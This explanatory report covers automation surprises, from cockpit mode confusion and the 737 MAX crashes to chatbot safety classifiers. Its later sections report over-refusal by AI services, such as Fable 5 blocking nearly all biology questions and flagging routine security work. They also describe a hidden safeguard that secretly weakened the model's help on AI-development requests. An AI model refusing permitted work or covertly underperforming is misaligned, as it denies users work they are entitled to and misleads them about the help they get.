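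Sarter and Woods illustrate this with an airliner that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot selected a lower altitude, which normally would not have changed the mode. But the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had selected before, and in that phase the same action started a mode called "open descent". The engines went to idle and the system ignored its programmed altitude limits. The crew discovered this only ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover.

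Such a discovery is an automation surprise, in which the machine does something its users did not expect or fails to do something they expected. This report uses "mode confusion" for the mistaken belief that comes before it. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, found that crews usually detect their mistake from the aircraft's behaviour, such as flying straight through a target altitude, rather than from the mode displays. By then they may have little time to recover. Woods and Sarter consider surprises most likely when a machine acts without an immediate command, its users don't fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do.

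### Twenty pilots in a simulator

To test pilots' mode awareness, Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. Fourteen had flown the aircraft on airline routes, and six were finishing their training on it. An instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control, while an observer introduced faults and recorded what the pilot did. The researchers asked the pilots questions during quiet parts of the flight.

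| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Describe how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots | 16 of 20 left out a necessary step |
| Predict the two main mode indications during take-off | 15 of 20 missed at least one |
| Give the altitude at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 15 of 20 could not |
| Name the three ways to leave the automatic approach mode | 17 of 20 could not name them all, and seven knew no procedure |

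Sixteen pilots left out the step of disconnecting the autothrottle, which controls engine power. Below 64 knots, it would push the throttles forward again after the pilot had pulled them back. Three of the 16 realised their omission when the researchers asked about it directly. They had the knowledge but did not apply it to the situation. One of the four pilots who gave the right answer did so because he thought it was standard procedure, and he did not know what would happen if the autothrottle stayed connected.

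Late in the flight, the observer switched off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The symbols for that signal disappeared from the main display, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at it. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing a symbol may be a poor way to announce a fault.

Pilots also entered a new target, such as an altitude, without activating the mode that would use it on 11 occasions. The six trainees accounted for nine of these. Experience therefore helped pilots operate the system more than it helped them understand it, since the two groups differed greatly on only three tasks.

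These figures don't measure how often pilots miss mode changes on ordinary flights. Sarter and Woods chose situations that their earlier research had suggested would cause trouble, and they asked pilots to describe the abandoned take-off, not to fly it. Much of the study tests whether pilots could predict mode changes rather than notice them. The disappearing symbols give the most direct evidence of pilots failing to see a change, but the researchers did not measure how long each pilot took to notice.

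A later and larger study supports the finding about understanding. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave airline pilots written descriptions of events in which properly working automation had behaved unexpectedly, and asked them to explain the events. They analysed 178 questionnaires. All the pilots considered the event after take-off, and half considered each of the other events.

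| What the aircraft did | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
|---|---|
| Flew past the radio beam leading to the runway after a sharp turn | 83% |
| Kept climbing when the pilot selected a new, lower altitude | 49% |
| Flew straight ahead when the pilot commanded a turn just after take-off | 48% |
| Failed to join the approach to a newly assigned runway | 29% |
| Missed the altitude limits on a programmed descent | 21% |

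Pilots did best on the event in which the plane overshot the beam, which can also happen in hand flying if the pilot turns too late. They did worst on events that depended on flight computer calculations they could not see. The failure to respond to a lower altitude resembles the Bangalore case, because the automation had already begun levelling off at the old altitude and treated the new command differently.

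Flying hours, experience with automation and the source of a pilot's training did not predict performance, which suggests that practice may not solve the problem. Mauro and colleagues acknowledge that some of the events might not apply to the aircraft a pilot was flying at the time, so some of the ignorance may have been harmless.

Partly automated cars put ordinary drivers in the same position with far less training. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024), by a NASA researcher, describes the driver as "on the loop", supervising a machine without directly controlling it but having to take over if it fails. It notes that some Tesla drivers have slept while their cars followed the traffic ahead. Manufacturers have responded with sensors that detect hands on the wheel and cameras that track the driver's eyes. These would have addressed the Tempe operator's distraction, but a driver with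 open eyes and both hands on the wheel can still be wrong about what the car is set to do.

### A surprise from a cruise control

*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes an incident from Degani's own driving. On a rainy night he set his car's cruise control to 40 mph. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles, and by then he had forgotten the cruise control was on. He then took an exit and lifted his foot, expecting the car to slow down before a curve. The cruise control resumed when the car fell just below 40 mph, and the jolt made him lose control as the car entered an intersection, which was empty.

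Andre and Degani represent the system as a diagram of states and the events that move it between them:

| State | Who controls the speed | Events that change the state |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Off | Driver | Switching on leads to 2 |
| 2. On, no speed set | Driver | Setting a speed leads to 5 |
| 3. Speed stored, not engaged | Driver | Pressing "resume" leads to 5 |
| 4. Engaged, but overridden by the accelerator | Driver | Falling to the set speed leads to 5; braking leads to 3 |
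| 5. Active | Machine | Pressing the accelerator leads to 4; braking leads to 3 |

Switching off leads from any state back to 1. Every change needs an action by the driver at that moment, except the move from 4 to 5, which happens when the car slows to the set speed.

Suppose the driver knows the whole table but does not remember the last ten miles. While the driver is pressing the accelerator, the car could be in state 2 or state 4. The switches are in the same position in both, and this car had no light showing that the cruise control was engaged. If the driver lifts their foot, the car keeps slowing in state 2, but in state 4 the cruise control takes over at 40 mph. So the driver can't predict what will happen, even with a perfect understanding of the system. Andre and Degani assume that a display should provide this information so that the driver doesn't have to rely on memory.

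Degani and the engineer Michael Heymann look for such problems systematically by drawing two diagrams, one of the machine and one of the user's understanding of it. They run both through the same events and search for combinations of states in which the two don't match. On the exit ramp, the machine was in state 4 while the driver thought he was simply driving. He could see nothing that contradicted this as the car slowed from 60 to 41 mph. At 40 mph, the machine moved to state 5, but he still thought he was simply driving.

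An "engaged" light would let the driver tell state 2 from state 4, but the driver would also need to see the set speed to know when the machine would take over. Designers could instead make the cruise control cancel itself after a long override. That would add another automatic change, and a driver who expected the car to hold 40 mph might be surprised when it kept slowing.

Bredereke and Lankenau turn the comparison into a formal definition. Let $M$ be the machine's behaviour and $U$ the behaviour that the user's understanding allows. A trace is a possible sequence of events, and a failure is a trace together with events that the system may refuse to carry out next. The user is safe from surprise if

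$$\text{traces}(M) \subseteq \text{traces}(U) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{failures}(M) \subseteq \text{failures}(U)$$

The first condition means that the machine never does anything the user thinks impossible, and the second that it always does what the user thinks certain. After someone dials a number, for example, a telephone may give a ringing tone or a busy tone, but it must give one of them and must not ring itself. A user who knows that both tones are possible won't be surprised by either. The cruise control broke the first condition, because Degani's picture of the car did not include it holding 40 mph by itself.

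The surprise can come well after the misunderstanding begins. In one of Bredereke and Lankenau's examples, a machine has four modes but its user knows of only three. The second input puts the machine into the mode the user doesn't know about, but the second and third responses are still what the user expects. Only the fourth is unexpected, so an investigator who looked only at the last input would miss the cause.

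The method's weak point is the second diagram, which shows the user's understanding of the system. People forget things, learn new ones and think about only part of a system at a time, so nobody can draw this diagram for a particular user with confidence. Analysts can base it on the training manual instead. If a pilot who had learned the manual perfectly would still be surprised, the fault is in the manual or the machine. The computer scientist John Rushby, whom Bredereke and Lankenau cite, thinks most reported automation surprises are of this kind, because the designs are too poor for any plausible understanding to match them.

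### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 killed 346 people. In both, a false reading from one sensor caused the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to start a scripted response that pushed the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines tended to pitch the nose up at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

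MCAS's logic was close to a classify-then-act design. If the measured angle passed a threshold, the software moved the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which draws on preliminary findings from both investigations, MCAS ran only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted. So the software moved the stabiliser by itself when the pilots had good reason to think they were flying by hand.

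Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle was still high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. This could repeat no matter how many times they corrected it.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall, and the left and right airspeed and altitude readings differed. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew corrected this and later extended the flaps for almost two minutes. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully correct the last few activations, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea.

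A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. After several activations, the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the motor that moved the stabiliser. He reconnected it, saw the problem return almost at once, and disconnected it again. The crew trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one. After MCAS had activated twice, the crew apparently used the cutout switches, which stopped MCAS but also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim, the quickest way to undo what MCAS had done. The aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the controls. About half a minute before impact, the data show two short electric trim commands from the pilots, which suggests they had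 reconnected the motor. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

#### The sensor

The two false readings had different causes. GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash* reports the Indonesian investigation's finding that the Lion Air aircraft's replacement sensor was misaligned by about 21 degrees. The NTSB concluded that something, most likely a bird, had struck the Ethiopian aircraft's sensor and broken off its vane, and complained that Ethiopia's final report omitted the NTSB's evidence for this. Better maintenance could have prevented the Lion Air fault, but it can't prevent bird strikes.

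#### The script's authority

A bad reading became dangerous because the script acted on one sensor and could repeat without limit. In both crashes the other sensor disagreed by a wide margin, so comparing the two would have shown that the reading was doubtful. Boeing later added this comparison, along with other changes that don't depend on anyone understanding the system. Boeing says in its statement on the Lion Air report that MCAS will activate only if both sensors agree and only once in response to a false reading, and that pilots will always be able to override it with the control column.

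Boeing rated the hazard of MCAS activating by mistake as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise the stabiliser's movement and correct it at once. It tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser the way MCAS would. But it did not simulate a false sensor reading, so the test pilots did not get the shaking column or the disagreeing instruments that came with the real fault. The NTSB found that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots' responses.

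#### The crew's knowledge

Before the Lion Air crash, pilots' manuals and training contained no information about MCAS, according to the Indonesian final report as quoted in the Phnom Penh Post. Information from an earlier flight did not reach the crew either. The earlier crew had not recorded in the log that the column shook throughout their flight or which checklist had helped, according to the report's findings as reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. The findings also criticise how the final flight's crew handled the aircraft, followed checklists and communicated.

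Knowledge was more widespread by the time of the Ethiopian crash. The NTSB says Boeing had sent information to every operator four months earlier. However, Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* notes that regulators required written instructions but not formal training.

Investigators still disagree about whether the Ethiopian crew could have recovered. The Ethiopian investigation attributed the crash to MCAS alone and, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, found that the crew could not have recovered without an applicable procedure or suitable training. The NTSB replied that the crew could have recovered by using existing procedures. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), the French investigators also considered pilot error important, but neither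 they nor the NTSB disputed Boeing's role.

The three flights suggest that knowing about a script matters less than its designers might hope. One crew landed safely without having heard of MCAS, and another crashed after airlines had received instructions for dealing with it. A script that did not start when sensor readings conflicted would have protected the crews more reliably.

### What a supervisor needs to know

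Someone who supervises a classify-then-act agent needs to know the label, how doubtful it is, which script is running, what the script will do next and how to stop it. The MAX crews had only fragments of this:

| Information | What the Lion Air crew had |
|---|---|
| Label: angle of attack too high | A stall warning, with nothing to connect it to the stabiliser |
| Doubt: two sensors far apart | Alerts about airspeed and altitude, which did not identify the cause |
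| Active script: MCAS | A moving trim wheel and heavier controls, but no name |
| Next action: another push after five seconds | Only what they could infer from the repetitions |
| How to stop it | Cutout switches, under a checklist that did not mention MCAS |

The Ethiopian crash shows that a supervisor also needs a way to reverse a script's effects without restarting the script, because stopping it doesn't undo what it has already done.

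Barshi asks for displays that announce a coming change of mode and warn when an expected change will not happen. His example is Korean Air Lines flight 007, which Soviet forces shot down in 1983 after it strayed off course. The aircraft had probably stayed in a mode that held a fixed heading, while its pilots thought it had switched to following their programmed route.

When some of an agent's possible mistakes are much worse than others, showing its confidence in the label is not enough. A driver who reads "side impact, 97%" would probably feel reassured, even if the other 3% is the chance that a person is under the car, which is reason enough to stay put. The display should show the possibility that would change the decision, for example "pulling over in five seconds; possible person underneath; press to hold". The probability must also be accurate, or the display will pass the classifier's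 error on to the supervisor.

People also need the information early enough to act on it. Cruise's taxi began to pull over too soon for anyone to read a display, and Uber's operator in Tempe had only a second to take over. In such cases, a supervisor is a safeguard only if the script waits in a safe state.

Dekker and Woods (2024), in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, warn of a machine that does the right thing for a situation it isn't in, as happens when a wrong label selects a sound script. They call such a machine "silent" when it gives people no sign of the mismatch. In seminar slides on AI agents, Woods (2025) applies the same warning to software that people give more authority, because the consequences of misbehaviour grow with the software's capabilities.

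### Would better displays help?

The aviation studies show convincingly that existing displays failed. A trial in which pilots with a new display outperformed pilots without it would be stronger evidence that better displays help. Sarter and Woods suggest several improvements, including a display of the system's past and predicted behaviour, and sounds or vibrations to signal mode changes, because pilots' eyes are already busy. They did not test these improvements, and they wrote in 1993 that researchers had barely begun the studies designers would need.

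Some displays are also likely to fail. The pilots who missed the vanishing symbols were looking at the right instrument. In Strasbourg, an indication of the descent mode was available, but the crew probably read the number without checking the mode. An unobtrusive indicator helps only people who already suspect they need it. This is a particular problem for confidence displays, because a supervisor who trusts the label has little reason to check them.

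Making every change more noticeable creates too many alerts. The NTSB cites research showing that competing alerts can overload people, narrow their attention and delay their response. It compares the MAX crashes with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, in which a series of failure messages did not help the crew identify the blocked airspeed sensors that had caused them. An "MCAS active" light might have helped, but only if it had stood out from the many other warnings in the cockpit.

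People also learn to ignore alerts that rarely matter, which is known as alarm fatigue. Suppose a car's label changes 60 times an hour and one change in 1,000 requires the supervisor to step in. If the car announces every change, the supervisor will hear about 17 hours of announcements for each one that matters. Suppose instead that the car announces only changes that would start a different script, and that these are one in 20. The supervisor will then hear three announcements an hour and one in 50 will matter, which is better but still gives the supervisor little reason to stay alert all day.

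The NTSB therefore recommended tools that identify the most urgent action when several alerts occur together. Such a tool could reduce the load on pilots, but it is also a classifier. If it picks the wrong fault, it will direct the crew to the wrong checklist with more authority than confusing alerts would have had. Its designers would also have to show the crew how uncertain its classification is.

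Changing the machine is often safer than adding a display. Sarter and Woods recommend reducing the number and complexity of modes where possible. They also discuss "management by consent", in which the machine and the people must agree to a change before it takes effect. Requiring consent would have stopped MCAS from acting unnoticed, but a pilot might take too long to agree in an emergency. They also point out that asking everyone to approve every input defeats the purpose of sharing the work.

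### Does "mode confusion" explain accidents?

A sceptic can object that "loss of mode awareness" merely renames what happened. If investigators infer the loss from a crew's wrong action, they can't then use it to explain that action. Bredereke and Lankenau found the idea of mode awareness surprisingly unclear despite years of research, and several of the papers they reviewed did not define it. Sarter and Woods themselves call the related term "situation awareness" just a label for several mental processes, such as directing attention and remembering what the machine has done. They argue that researchers should study those processes instead of searching for the perfect definition.

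Other critics think the term suggests the wrong cause. Rachid Hourizi and Peter Johnson argue that people lose track of the mode because they lack knowledge about the task and look for signs that confirm what they already believe, not simply because they fail to see it. If so, a brighter indicator may help little, and training people to look for contrary evidence might help more.

Woods and Sarter argue for treating a surprise as a breakdown in coordination, mainly as an alternative to blaming either the pilot or "over-automation". Their reason is that the same display can be adequate for one crew and misleading for another. They also warn that reviewers who know in hindsight which indication mattered find it hard to imagine how anyone could have missed it. But "coordination breakdown" can also become an empty label if it spreads responsibility so widely that nobody has to change anything.

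*Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that classifying failures by type may not directly improve understanding of how to prevent them, but can help testers look for hazards before a system goes into use.

The formal approach best answers the sceptic because it can identify a confusion before anybody makes a mistake. Analysts can use the cruise control diagram to predict a surprise from the design alone and to find the missing information that would prevent it. Comparing the MAX's software with its flight manual would have revealed a mismatch immediately, because MCAS was in the software but not in the manual. But only a test with the complete fault could have shown how a crew would cope with a shaking control column, conflicting instruments and a nose that kept dropping, and Boeing had left most of the fault out of its tests.

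## What happens when a classifier decides how a chatbot responds?

Chatbots can also change mode without instruction from their users. Some of the largest services run a separate classifier beside the language model that writes the answers. The classifier examines a request, or the way someone uses their account, and assigns a label such as "cybersecurity" or "probably under 18". The label determines which model answers and under what rules. The company has fixed these options in advance, but nobody has scripted the words, because a language model still writes the answer.

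The service may pass a request to another model, refuse it, or move the user to a restricted version of the product. The same label can lead to different responses depending on how the request reaches the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for its model Claude Fable 5, explains that a flagged request in Anthropic's own apps goes to a weaker model, and the user sees a notice. A program that uses Fable 5 through the developer API gets a refusal and a reason, unless its developer has set up a fallback. OpenAI's ChatGPT has a restricted version for people it classifies as under 18.

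### About a hundred false alarms for each true one

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate filter flags mostly harmless ones. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 99% of the harmful requests but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, the results would be:

| True state | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
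| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The filter flags about 101 harmless requests for each harmful one, so the probability that a flagged request is harmful is just under 1%. To flag equal numbers of each, the filter would have to flag only about 1 in 10,000 harmless requests.

Such a filter may still be worth using. To minimize expected loss, the service should block every flagged request if letting a harmful one through is more than 101 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. A fallback model makes false alarms less serious, because people with harmless requests still get an answer.

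A second check can remove many of the false alarms. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article about the later Anthropic model Claude Opus 5, describes a probe that reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes on only the requests it flags. In the example above, the second check would examine only about 1% of requests, so it could be slower and more thorough. If it confirmed 95% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones, the service would block 94 harmful and 500 harmless requests, or about five false alarms for each harmful request blocked. It would also miss six harmful requests instead of one. The improvement depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first.

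### ChatGPT's two experiences

OpenAI described its plan for estimating users' ages in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) and began introducing the system on 20 January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. The model uses the account's age, the times of day when its owner is active, patterns of use and the owner's stated age.

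Adults get the ordinary ChatGPT. People classified as under 18 get a version that reduces exposure to graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, sexual or violent role play, and content that promotes extreme dieting.

When OpenAI is not confident about someone's age, or has too little information, it uses the under-18 version. This resembles a reject option with a cautious fallback, but it helps only if the model's confidence is low for the people it misclassifies. A minor classified as an adult with high confidence still gets the adult version.

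An adult in the under-18 version, which OpenAI had named ChatGPT for Teens by late November 2026, can appeal by verifying their age through Persona, an identity-verification company. Persona may ask for a live selfie, an identity document or both. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that a new prediction can also move an account from the adult version to the teen one, and OpenAI then sends an email and a prompt to verify. Once someone has verified their age, OpenAI stops running predictions on the account.

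In January, OpenAI promised that users placed in the wrong age group would always have a quick way to confirm their age. Its November help page guarantees the age check only to adults whom a new prediction has moved to a different age group. For other users, its availability depends on the account.

Appeals also correct only one kind of error. An adult who wrongly loses access has a reason to appeal, but a 15-year-old who is given the adult version does not. If OpenAI judged the system by its appeals, it would learn about the adults it had wrongly restricted but very little about the minors it had missed.

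### The 12% figure and adult mode

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults, and that ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week. If the rate applied to all of them, about 12 million minors a week would have had the adult version. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* gives the same percentage but takes it from the same Journal report, so it is not independent confirmation. OpenAI's two announcements and its help page give no error rate for minors or adults.

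We can't judge the classifier well from the 12% alone. We would also need to know how many adults it treats as minors. A system that labeled a random 12% of users as adults would also misclassify 12% of minors, but it would restrict 88% of adults.

The harm from each error depends on what the adult version contains. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an adult mode that would allow erotic conversations. A minor misclassified as an adult could then also get access to erotica, so the same 12% error rate would cause more harm. OpenAI's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan in January 2026. They argued that minors would inevitably gain access, and that AI-generated erotica could encourage unhealthy emotional dependence.

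Adult mode should lower the threshold for restricting a user, as an invented example shows. If treating a minor as an adult is 10 times as bad as treating an adult as a minor, the system should restrict anyone with more than a 9% probability of being under 18. If erotica makes the first mistake 100 times as bad as the second, the threshold falls to about 1%, and every adult scored between 1% and 9% would have to prove their age or lose access. OpenAI could avoid restricting those adults by asking for proof of age only before erotic conversations and relying on predictions for everything else.

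OpenAI had planned to launch adult mode in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch indefinitely, but said the feature was still coming. The help page on age prediction from late November does not mention adult mode.

### Claude Fable 5's fallbacks

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, to a small group of approved partners. At launch, Anthropic said that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would respond instead when safeguards were triggered by requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, which means extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one. It said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and would sometimes catch harmless requests because it had tuned them cautiously.

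The 5% is a share of all sessions, most of which probably had nothing to do with the restricted subjects, and it includes correct flags. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief mistakenly treats it as a false-positive rate, and reports seeing far more false alarms than that in tests, often set off by terms from routine defensive work. The 5% and the practitioner's report can both be accurate. If 4% of sessions concerned security or biology and nearly all of those triggered a flag, the overall rate would stay below 5%, but a specialist would get a fallback almost every time.

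Independent tests found this kind of concentration. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. It scored Fable 5 in two ways, once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once with each refusal counted as a failure:

| Test | With fallback answers | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
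| Vals AI's overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The overall score barely changed, but the score on science questions from an academic test fell by almost 38 percentage points. The classifiers must therefore have flagged at least that share of the science questions.

Even some supporters thought the safeguards were too sensitive. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, calling them "a little too trigger-happy for launch". In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

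Anthropic chose to accept many of these false alarms. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", in which the cybersecurity classifiers trigger on requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. The margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At the end of June, Anthropic added a classifier to block a particular kind of request and acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless coding and debugging work.

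The biology filter was broader still. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it intentionally launched with almost all biology queries blocked, mainly because beneficial and harmful research can look alike. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic also argued that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

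On 7 August, Anthropic announced a narrower biology filter. It had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should flag, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new data. In its own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork should see most of the benefit. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, now to Opus 5.

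The 85% figure measures how often fallbacks happen, not how many of the remaining ones are mistakes or whether the new filter misses more harmful requests. A company can reduce fallbacks by raising the threshold, which lets more harmful requests through, or by making the classifier better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic says the classifier has improved at this and still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. But the announcement gives no miss rate before or after the change, so the benefit to ordinary users is clearer than the effect on safety.

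Cybersecurity took longer to improve. Axios reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it said some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic's billing rules also suggest that cybersecurity flags were less accurate than those for biology, distillation and AI development. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, users pay for some requests that those three classifiers block before any answer appears, because false positives are rarest there. Requests blocked at that stage for other reasons are free.

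The November version, Fable 5.2, still sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that security teams and life scientists can apply for adjusted safeguards. Vetting applicants changes the base rate of harmful requests. If only 1 in a million requests from approved users is harmful, the filter in the earlier example would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each true one, so a more permissive setting makes sense for these users.

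### How one flag affects a whole task

After a fallback in Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays with the weaker model unless the user switches back. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so material the user never typed can trigger a switch. An agent on a long task may read hundreds of files, and if one causes a false alarm near the start, the weaker model may do nearly all the work.

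Suppose a task has 50 steps, each with an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm that switches the task to a weaker model. About 22% of tasks will have at least one false alarm. If each switch lasts for one step, the weaker model handles 0.5% of all steps. If it lasts for the rest of the task, the weaker model handles about 12%. Earlier false alarms then affect more steps, with 49 affected by one at step 2 and only two by one at step 49.

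Anthropic's System Card contains a measurement of lasting fallbacks in practice. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a set of 89 computing tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Anthropic averaged the scores over five attempts at each task:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5, without the fallback | 88.0% |
| Fable 5, with 20.9% of attempts switching to Opus 4.8 for the remainder | 84.3% |
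| Opus 4.8 throughout | 82.7% |

Mythos 5 outscored Opus 4.8 by 5.3 points. Fable 5 lost 3.7 points, but it would have lost about a fifth of the 5.3-point gap, or 1.1 points, if the switched attempts had been typical and had gone as well as Opus 4.8's own attempts.

The loss may be larger because the flagged tasks are the ones on which the stronger model has its biggest advantage, or because Opus 4.8 does worse when it takes over half-finished work. With about 445 attempts per model, each score has a standard error of one to two points, so chance could also explain much of the difference. A separate score for the attempts that switched models would help narrow this down, but Anthropic does not give one.

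For a second test, Agents' Last Exam, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself, and that the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 supplied some or all of the response. However, the classifiers diverted mainly science tasks, which may have been harder for any model. Neither evaluation isolated the effect of an early misrouting, which would require running the same tasks with and without a forced switch and varying when the switch happens.

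The testers also had trouble finding out which model had done the work. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded a switch between models as a separate log entry, not in the text of the answer. Anyone who didn't know to check the log could easily have credited Fable 5 with the work of Opus 4.8, a form of mode confusion.

### A safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic also launched Fable 5 with a safeguard designed to be invisible to users. It applied to requests about developing the most advanced language models, such as building the computer systems that train them. According to the original description, quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert on Interconnects, Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make its help less effective. It could do this by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity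 or applying a small amount of extra training.

Anthropic wanted to limit this help because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. It hid the limit for a separate reason. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust enough takes time. It said it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives.

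This argument has some merit. A company that expects people to study a filter's boundary needs a wide safety margin around it, and harmless requests fall inside that margin. If nobody can see the boundary, the margin can be smaller. Goldman reports Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

That percentage is how often the safeguard would act, not how often it would be wrong. If 1 request in 10,000 were a genuine target, at least two-thirds of the interventions would be mistakes. Outsiders also could not check the claim that there were very few false positives, because the people affected would not have known they had anything to report.

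Each mistake could also do more harm than a visible fallback. Someone who sees a notice can take the question elsewhere, but someone who gets a weakened answer without one may spend days building on it, or abandon a good idea because the model's version of it failed. According to the System Card, early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning. A user who saw such a failure would probably have blamed the model or their own instructions.

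Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters, even sensitive ones. He objected that the hidden one misled users, and said that he could no longer trust the model in his own field. His objection applies well beyond the 0.03%, because researchers could not tell a weakened answer from an ordinary bad one and so had reason to doubt any disappointing answer about building models. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said that it strengthened the case that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly.

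Other critics objected to the restriction itself, and making the safeguard visible does not address their objections. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the work it was hindering elsewhere, which would increase the imbalance of power. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restriction altogether.

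Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June, the day after the launch, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It now sends flagged requests about developing advanced models to an Opus model and tells the user, as it does in the other restricted areas, and it gives developers a reason for each refusal. These changes let users see the classifiers' errors, but the company warned that false positives might become more frequent while it refined the new classifiers.

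### Who can correct a mistake

The branches differ in who is able to notice a wrong label and what that person can do about it:

| Branch | Who can notice a mistake | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback with a notice | The user, immediately | Report it or use another service |
| Refusal sent to a program | The developer, from the stated reason | Report it or set up a fallback |
| Fallback recorded only in a log | Anyone who reads the log, perhaps after the task | Repeat the work or discount the result |
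| Adult placed in ChatGPT for Teens | The user, from an email or the account settings | Verify their age, if the account allows it |
| Minor given the adult version | Perhaps a parent | Use parental controls on a linked account |
| Hidden limit on the model's help | Only the company | Find the error in its own checks |

Visible errors also help the company improve its classifier. Anthropic asks users to report mistaken blocks and says the reports help it narrow the safeguards. If users couldn't tell that the classifier had changed a response, Anthropic would have to find mistakes by reviewing conversations itself, and it would have less pressure to look because few people would complain.

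The reports are still a biased sample. They come from people with harmless requests, since someone whose harmful request got through has no reason to report it. A company that adjusted its filter only in response to complaints would therefore keep loosening it. To find the harmful requests the filter misses, the company needs separate tests with known answers, such as requests that experts have written and labelled.

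A notice is also useful only if someone reads it in time. In a conversation, the user sees it before relying on the answer. When an agent works overnight, the user may not see the notice until morning, after the weaker model has finished the task. Anthropic lets users of its apps turn off automatic switching, so a flag pauses the conversation instead. This prevents an unnoticed change of model, but a single false alarm can stop the work until the user comes back.

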